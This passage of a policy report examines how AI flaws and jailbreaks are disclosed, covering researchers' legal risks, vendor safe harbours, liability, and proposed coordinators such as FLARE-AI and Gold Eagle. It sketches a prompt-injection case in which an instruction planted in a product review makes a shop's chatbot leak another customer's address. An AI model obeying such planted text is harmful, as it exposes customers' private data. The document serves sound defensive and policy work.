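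The refusal did not make this research illegal. Typing a question into a chatbot does not normally bypass a digital lock. But a researcher whose method might count as a bypass, such as evading a block on an account, can rely on a specific exemption only if the work qualifies as security research. The next round opens in October 2027, and *Policy Pulse* reports that researchers plan to ask for an exemption again.

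British researchers have less protection. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes unauthorised access a crime and contains no defence for good-faith research. In spring 2026 the CyberUp campaign, which wants such a defence, listed eight places that it said already gave security professionals legal protection, including France, Germany, Australia and the United States. US protection is weaker than the list implies, because it rests mainly on a policy that prosecutors could withdraw. Under CyberUp's proposed defence, courts would weigh the harm and benefit of the research, whether it was proportionate, and the researcher's intent and competence.

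Good intentions may not protect a researcher when the model's output is itself illegal. In many countries, possessing sexual images of children is a crime whatever the reason, so a researcher who saves such an image as evidence of a broken safeguard may commit an offence by keeping or sending it. Longpre and colleagues found that only one of the 12 reporting systems they studied gave any guidance on this, and only three accepted anonymous reports. In November 2025 the UK government proposed letting authorised organisations test models for this kind of output, but this would not protect a member of the public who came across it by accident.

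### Why one vendor's permission is not enough

Vendors can reduce these risks with a safe harbour, but many safe harbours were written for ordinary software. Barton-Cooper and Gleave observe that a company may promise safety to people who report vulnerabilities but define "vulnerability" to exclude jailbreaks. A researcher could then follow the reporting rules and still be unsure whether the promise applies.

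In January 2026 HackerOne published a safe harbour specifically for AI research, which companies can adopt. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, take no legal action over it, and waive terms of service that would forbid it. The company also agrees to support the researcher if someone else brings a claim. Authorisation protects researchers more than a promise not to sue does. Computer misuse laws generally depend on whether the owner gave permission, so authorisation can also help against a prosecution.

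But a company can authorise access only to systems it controls, and HackerOne's text is limited in that way. In the example of the shop's support chatbot, suppose the application vendor has adopted the safe harbour, and a researcher plants an instruction in a product review on the shop's website. The chatbot reads the review, sends it to a rented model, and returns another customer's address from the shop's database. The test involved the shop, the application vendor and the model provider, but only the application vendor had agreed to it.

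| Company | What it can permit | What it cannot permit |
|---|---|---|
| Application vendor | Testing the chatbot's code and the vendor's own servers | Reading the shop's customer records, or breaking the model provider's rules |
| Shop | Testing its website and its order database | Attacking the vendor's servers or other shops' data |
| Model provider | Trying to get around the model's safeguards | Entering the vendor's or the shop's systems |

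The vendor's promise would not stop the shop from suing the researcher or reporting them to the police. The model provider might block the account that sent the hostile text. Here that account belongs to the vendor, so every shop using the chatbot could lose service. None of the three companies can waive the rights of the customer whose address leaked.

Permission from all three would be best, but a researcher often does not know which model the vendor rents. The vendor can solve much of this problem by setting up a test copy of the chatbot with invented customers and clearing the tests with its model provider in advance. The researcher can then show that the chatbot leaks addresses without seeing a real one. But a test copy will not show how each shop has configured its own chatbot, and for a flaw shared by 40 vendors the researcher might need 40 such arrangements. For open-source products,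 researchers can avoid most of the problem by checking the published code on their own computers.

### Does fear of liability keep vendors silent?

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that some vendors deliberately ignore reports to limit their legal risk. They cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a developer may avoid documenting its model's risks because "creating such a record might later help plaintiffs establish negligence". To win a negligence case, an injured person usually has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care. A reply acknowledging a researcher's report would be useful evidence because it would show that the company knew of the danger.

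Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that vendors' silence "may" come from concern about liability, and they cite a 2026 bill as support. OpenAI testified in April in favour of SB 3444, an Illinois proposal to limit developers' liability for mass harm caused by advanced AI, but withdrew its support after public criticism. Anthropic had lobbied against the bill from the start. The episode shows that liability matters to at least one large developer, but not that any company has left a report unanswered because of it. Understaffing and poorly monitored inboxes are simpler explanations, and small vendors with no reporting channel have probably never asked a lawyer about liability.

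The argument is also stronger for a company's own tests than for outside reports. A company can avoid creating a record by not running a test, but a researcher who emails a report keeps a dated copy, which a court could easily treat as proof that the company had been warned. Ignoring the warning would then look worse than investigating it and deciding, with reasons, that the risk was small. Lawyers may still advise against putting much in writing, so fear of liability could plausibly lead to short, unhelpful replies even if it rarely stops companies from replying.

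European law weakens the incentive further. Under the CRA, notifying the authorities does not in itself increase the liability of the manufacturer or researcher who does it, though it does not excuse the flaw or any crime committed in finding it. Manufacturers may still feel some temptation not to look too closely, because the 24-hour reporting period starts only when they become aware of an attack. But a customer's complaint or a news report can also start it, and a company that ignored one would risk a large fine.

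A new EU directive on product liability also applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and people who suffer injury, property damage or loss of data because of a defect can claim compensation without proving negligence. The vendor's knowledge of the defect therefore matters much less, so it gains little by avoiding a record that it was warned. A vendor can also be liable for harm caused by failing to supply a security update that was within its control, which gives it a reason to read the vulnerability reports it receives.

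## What changes to AI flaw reporting have been proposed, and would they work?

No law in Europe or the United States requires a vendor that learns of a shared flaw to warn every other vendor whose product has it. Several groups have proposed voluntary ways to pass on such warnings. Some would give the job to software or an independent organisation, and others to model providers or the government.

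### One form, many recipients

A researcher who wants to report a jailbreak that works on a dozen companies' models may have to fill in a dozen forms. That could take a day or more, according to *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026). On 1 July 2026, the piece announced the release of FLARE-AI, an open-source website that turns one set of answers into a report for many organisations.

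Longpre and colleagues designed it after comparing 12 reporting systems from AI developers, security bodies such as CERT/CC, and public databases of AI failures. The shortest form, one of OpenAI's, had 7 fields, and MITRE's had 53. Only three systems accepted anonymous reports. Eight had some process for sharing reports with other organisations, but the researchers found little evidence that AI developers shared them with competitors. They describe five problems:

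- **Finding the right channel.** Many AI researchers did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic took reports, and even fewer knew about CERT/CC.
- **Scope.** Each system accepts different kinds of flaw and sorts them into different categories, so a report written for one does not fit another.
- **Missing details.** Long forms put reporters off, while short ones leave out what the recipient needs. Only CERT/CC and Google asked whether the flaw was already public or soon would be, although recipients said this affected how urgently they had to act.
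- **Sharing.** Recipients rarely pass reports on.
- **Illegal material.** Few systems explain what to do when the evidence itself is a crime to possess.

Between June and August 2025, the researchers also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Fourteen were academics, nine worked for AI developers and four for coordination bodies. None of the listed organisations was a small application vendor, which matters because such vendors are the hardest to reach.

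The form begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the answer to the last is yes, the site refuses the report and directs the reporter to the proper authorities. The other two answers determine which questions come next. Reporters must fill in six fields and can fill in up to 30. The site then suggests recipients based on the products named, and the reporter chooses among them. The report is in a standard machine-readable format, so recipients can load it into their own systems. The reporter can also download it and send it without the site keeping a copy.

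Reports sent to CERT/CC enter VINCE, its online case-management platform. Carnegie Mellon University says CERT/CC specialists review each report and, if it warrants action, contact the affected developers and the companies that build on their products. The specialists can also issue CVE IDs and public notes.

So far, only FLARE-AI's reporting form has been tested. Security researchers used prototypes to report real flaws they had found earlier, and the designers then fixed confusing terms and added "unknown" as an answer. This is reasonable evidence that people can complete a report. There are no results yet on whether FLARE-AI leads people to report more flaws or helps vendors fix them faster, and Longpre and colleagues leave those questions to future research. When the site opened, it could deliver reports to only a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. For the others, it produced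 a list of recipients and a file for reporters to send themselves.

Longpre and colleagues also defer work on flaws that spread through the AI supply chain, such as those that pass from a model to versions trained from it. FLARE-AI can therefore help a reporter who already knows which products are affected, but it cannot find any that the reporter has missed.

Sending a full report to many companies at once also conflicts with CERT/CC's advice that a vendor should accept an embargo before seeing the details. A FLARE-AI report can state when the reporter intends to publish, but the recipient sees the details of the flaw before it can agree to wait. For a dangerous flaw, it would be safer to select only CERT/CC and let it approach the vendors. This gives up much of the convenience, though the reporter would still have only six required fields to fill in, compared with 13 on CERT/CC's own form.

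### A coordination centre for AI flaws

FLARE-AI carries out part of a plan that Longpre and a larger group of co-authors proposed in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (March 2025). They argued that outsiders who test AI systems lacked a culture of reporting, places to report and legal protection. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) summarises their remedies. Evaluators would follow a checklist and write standard reports. Providers would protect good-faith researchers and pay "flaw bounties", which would extend bug bounties to other kinds of flaw. A new Disclosure Coordination Center would help route reports to everyone affected.

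If such a centre had staff, they could do things that a form cannot, such as recognising that five reports describe the same flaw, asking a reporter for missing evidence, or repeatedly contacting a vendor that did not answer.

CERT/CC already coordinates disclosure for software, so a second coordinator might only give researchers another contact to find. FLARE-AI's designers seem to have accepted this, since they connected their site to CERT/CC instead of waiting for a new body. But CERT/CC deals with vulnerabilities, and a flaw such as three companies' models all giving worse medical advice to women would fall outside that scope. A researcher could record the problem in a public database, but the three in the survey that collect such cases (AVID, AIID and AIAAIC) had no process for sharing reports with affected companies. The case for a new centre is strongest for flaws of this kind, which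 Coordinated Flaw Disclosure also tries to cover.

### An independent clearinghouse for jailbreaks

Barton-Cooper and Gleave object to companies grading jailbreaks themselves and silencing the people who report them. They propose a clearinghouse, an independent organisation that would accept jailbreaks all year and grade them on a common scale, with outside specialists checking whether the model's answers were really dangerous. It would notify all affected developers and relevant government bodies at the same time, under a limited embargo. Afterwards, it would help the researcher publish, pay a bounty funded by the developers, and release figures on the number and severity of each model's jailbreaks and how long they took to fix.

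The clearinghouse would also help developers share fixes, for instance by hosting examples for training filters, which could save a lot of work. Research by one of the two authors found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple public techniques. Coordinating hundreds of separate disclosures would be impractical, but a few examples are sometimes enough to block a whole class of jailbreaks.

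Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to act without waiting for this. Developers could already publish their grading rules and let an independent expert hear appeals. If a company overruled the expert, its leadership would have to approve the decision, and the published statistics would include it. Longpre and colleagues report that an independent panel settled disputes at a public model-testing event in 2024, so such appeals are practical at least on a small scale. Developers could also narrow their non-disclosure agreements. According to *Policy Pulse*, CISA and its partner agencies told vendors in July 2026 guidance to drop terms that prevent researchers from ever disclosing a finding.

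The clearinghouse might not be independent, because developers would pay for its bounties, help write its severity scale and decide whether to take part. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that developers would benefit too, because they would hear of jailbreaks before an incident and face fewer embarrassing surprises. They also expect pressure from regulators to grow. Their argument is plausible for developers that already run jailbreak programmes, but less so for one that excludes jailbreaks or leaves reports unanswered.

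The plan also requires identity checks for everyone who submits a jailbreak. The checks would help keep dangerous material away from impostors, but some people who now post jailbreaks under a pseudonym would probably keep posting them instead of submitting them. The published figures could also mislead, since a model may have more recorded jailbreaks simply because more people tested it. Comparing the time taken to fix jailbreaks would be fairer.

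### Sharing between companies and with the government

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want members of the Frontier Model Forum to routinely exchange examples and fixes under their existing sharing agreement, much as makers of self-driving cars share crash data. This may be the fastest route, because the company that confirms a jailbreak can warn the others directly, but it doesn't help companies outside the Forum.

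Competitors that exchange information may also worry about antitrust law. In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives companies some protection from antitrust and other liability when they share information about cyber threats. The law firm Wiley Rein's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) gave the law's expiry date as 30 September 2026. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) still described the law as nearing expiry, so Congress had presumably extended it briefly. CNAS (2026) points out that the Trump administration's plans for AI security rely heavily on the cooperation the law makes possible. If the law lapsed, companies could still agree by contract to keep each other's reports confidential, but a contract would not protect them from an antitrust case.

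One of those plans was an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, or AI-ISAC. Companies in an industry use an ISAC to warn each other about attacks. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 assigned three parts of the government to set one up for AI, as Cybersecurity Dive reported. In February 2026, the CISA official Nick Andersen described it as the subject of an "ongoing policy dialogue" and knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). It does not appear to have opened since. IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues for using the existing centres instead, but IT-ISAC runs one of them and so has a stake in the decision.

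In June 2026, President Trump ordered the creation of Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, which launched on 14 July. The Treasury, CISA and the Department of War run it. It is meant to check the growing number of reports from AI tools, remove duplicates and get patches out faster. The White House (2026) said at the launch that Gold Eagle had already begun taking in and prioritizing vulnerabilities. Reports come in through CERT/CC's VINCE platform, so Gold Eagle, like FLARE-AI, depends on CERT/CC.

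Gold Eagle focuses on vulnerabilities that AI finds in any kind of software. It would cover a flaw in an AI framework, but probably not a jailbreak. Participation is voluntary, and Gold Eagle cannot order a company to fix anything. Katie Moussouris, a disclosure specialist, observes in Luta Security's *Gold Eagle* that Gold Eagle can prevent duplicate work only among its participants, and that researchers elsewhere will keep reporting directly to maintainers.

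Opinions of Gold Eagle are mixed. Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) quotes Alex Stamos, now at the security company Corridor, as saying that the private sector is "doing a great job" and that the government should rebuild CISA instead. Dan Lorenc, whose company Chainguard runs its own coordination project, thinks few people will report to Gold Eagle first but that it could help with flaws of national importance. Moussouris thinks it could be valuable if it checks reports before they reach maintainers and then sends the fixes to everyone affected.

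At least three industry projects started at about the same time: Chainguard's Athena, the Linux Foundation's Akrites, and IBM and Red Hat's Lightwell. In August 2026 the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group associated with NVIDIA, announced plans for another, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (Muncaster, 2026, *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*). Researchers, who used to have too few places to report a shared flaw, may soon have to work out which of several coordinators to tell, and in what order.

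### Three models, two frameworks and 200 apps

Suppose a researcher finds that three companies' models follow hidden instructions written in a certain way, and that two open-source frameworks carry out the resulting requests without checking them. Two of the three model providers belong to the Frontier Model Forum. 200 small companies sell apps built on these models and frameworks, but the researcher doesn't know who they are. In the table, each arrangement is assumed to work as its backers intend.

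| Arrangement | Who passes on the warning | Who hears before publication | Who is missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLARE-AI | The website, then CERT/CC if it takes the case | The three model providers, and probably both frameworks | Nearly all the apps |
| Disclosure Coordination Center | The centre | The three providers, both frameworks and any apps it can identify | Most of the apps |
| Jailbreak clearinghouse | The clearinghouse | The three providers and some government bodies | Both frameworks and all the apps |
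| Frontier Model Forum | The member that received the report | The two providers that are members | The third provider, both frameworks and all the apps |
| Gold Eagle | CERT/CC and the agencies | The providers and frameworks if the flaw seems important enough, and perhaps some operators of critical infrastructure | Most of the apps |

The jailbreak clearinghouse might also turn the report away, because the flaw is prompt injection and not a jailbreak.

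All five arrangements would miss most of the small apps, because nobody has a list of them and a better form would not provide one. Even if someone compiled the list and emailed all 200 companies, only about 12 would read the report, assuming they behaved like the website owners in the 2016 experiment.

Model providers could do much better by putting a warning in the control panel their customers already use. Such a warning would probably help small vendors more than any change to the reporting form, but none of the proposals appears to require one. It would still not reach vendors whose apps use downloaded models.

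It would also make more sense to tell companies in stages. The three providers and two frameworks would hear first and prepare their fixes, and the 200 app companies would get a short warning just before publication. That warning could advise them to restrict what their apps are allowed to do without explaining how the attack works. If each company has a 1 per cent chance of leaking, an embargo among the first five has about a 5 per cent chance of failing. Including the app companies raises that to 87 per cent.

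### A store of unfixed flaws

A coordinator that collects reports from everywhere will hold descriptions of many unfixed flaws. Moussouris asks why an attacker would break into a thousand organisations when one break-in could hit the "bug jackpot". When Gold Eagle opened, the administration had not explained how it would protect sensitive data (SC Media, *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination*, 2026). In late November 2026, an intruder got into systems at the Treasury's financial crimes unit (Bracken, *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate*, 2026). The breach has no known connection to Gold Eagle, but the Treasury is one of the departments that run the initiative.

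A store of unfixed flaws becomes more dangerous as the backlog grows. If 100 reports arrive each week and each stays open for two weeks, the store holds about 200 unfixed flaws at any time, compared with about 1,200 if each stays open for 12 weeks. Hiring more people to process reports therefore also improves security.

FLARE-AI has no central store, but every recipient still has a copy of each report. A small vendor's inbox may be easier to break into than VINCE, though a thief would get one flaw there instead of a thousand. A coordinator could reduce the risk by keeping only a summary, the contacts and the dates, and leaving the working attack with the reporter and the vendors. This would be harder for the jailbreak clearinghouse, because the examples it shared for training filters would have to include real jailbreaks. If a collection of jailbreaks for biological and chemical weapons were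 stolen, the theft might do more harm than the sharing would prevent.

### Who would pay, and who would join?

Easier reporting makes more work for the people who receive the reports. *Policy Pulse* relays figures from Anthropic's Glasswing programme, which by July 2026 had found 6,202 serious vulnerabilities in more than 1,000 open-source projects. About nine in ten of those that people had checked were real, but some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write patches. Moussouris counted patches for only 97 of nearly 1,600 valid bugs on Anthropic's public dashboard, though the dashboard may have been out of date. If a new system only delivers reports faster, small projects could easily end up with longer queues without fixing more bugs.

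Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that machine-readable reports may also favour large companies, which can afford to connect their systems to FLARE-AI. A two-person company is unlikely to write software for a report it may receive once a year. An email that explains the flaw in plain words and includes a tested fix would be much more useful to a company that small.

The coordinators are also short of money. The White House announced that Gold Eagle would use the government's existing resources, but Moussouris told Cybersecurity Dive that CERT/CC does not have enough analysts for a programme of this size. Reports could wait for weeks or even months, according to the article, and FLARE-AI will send CERT/CC more of them. Paying for more analysts at CERT/CC would probably achieve more than opening another clearinghouse, since two of the arrangements already depend on its analysts. Moussouris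 also wants governments to fund open-source maintainers and to consider making commercial vendors liable for insecure software, because voluntary investment has not been enough.

Competition may be harder to overcome than cost. A developer that tells its rivals about a jailbreak helps them fix their models, and one that publishes its own figures first may look less safe than a rival that publishes nothing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that each developer announce that it will adopt a shared severity scale if its competitors do. Nobody would then have to go first, and a company that refused would have to explain why. This promise is easy to make, but a single large developer that stayed out could give the others an excuse to do nothing.
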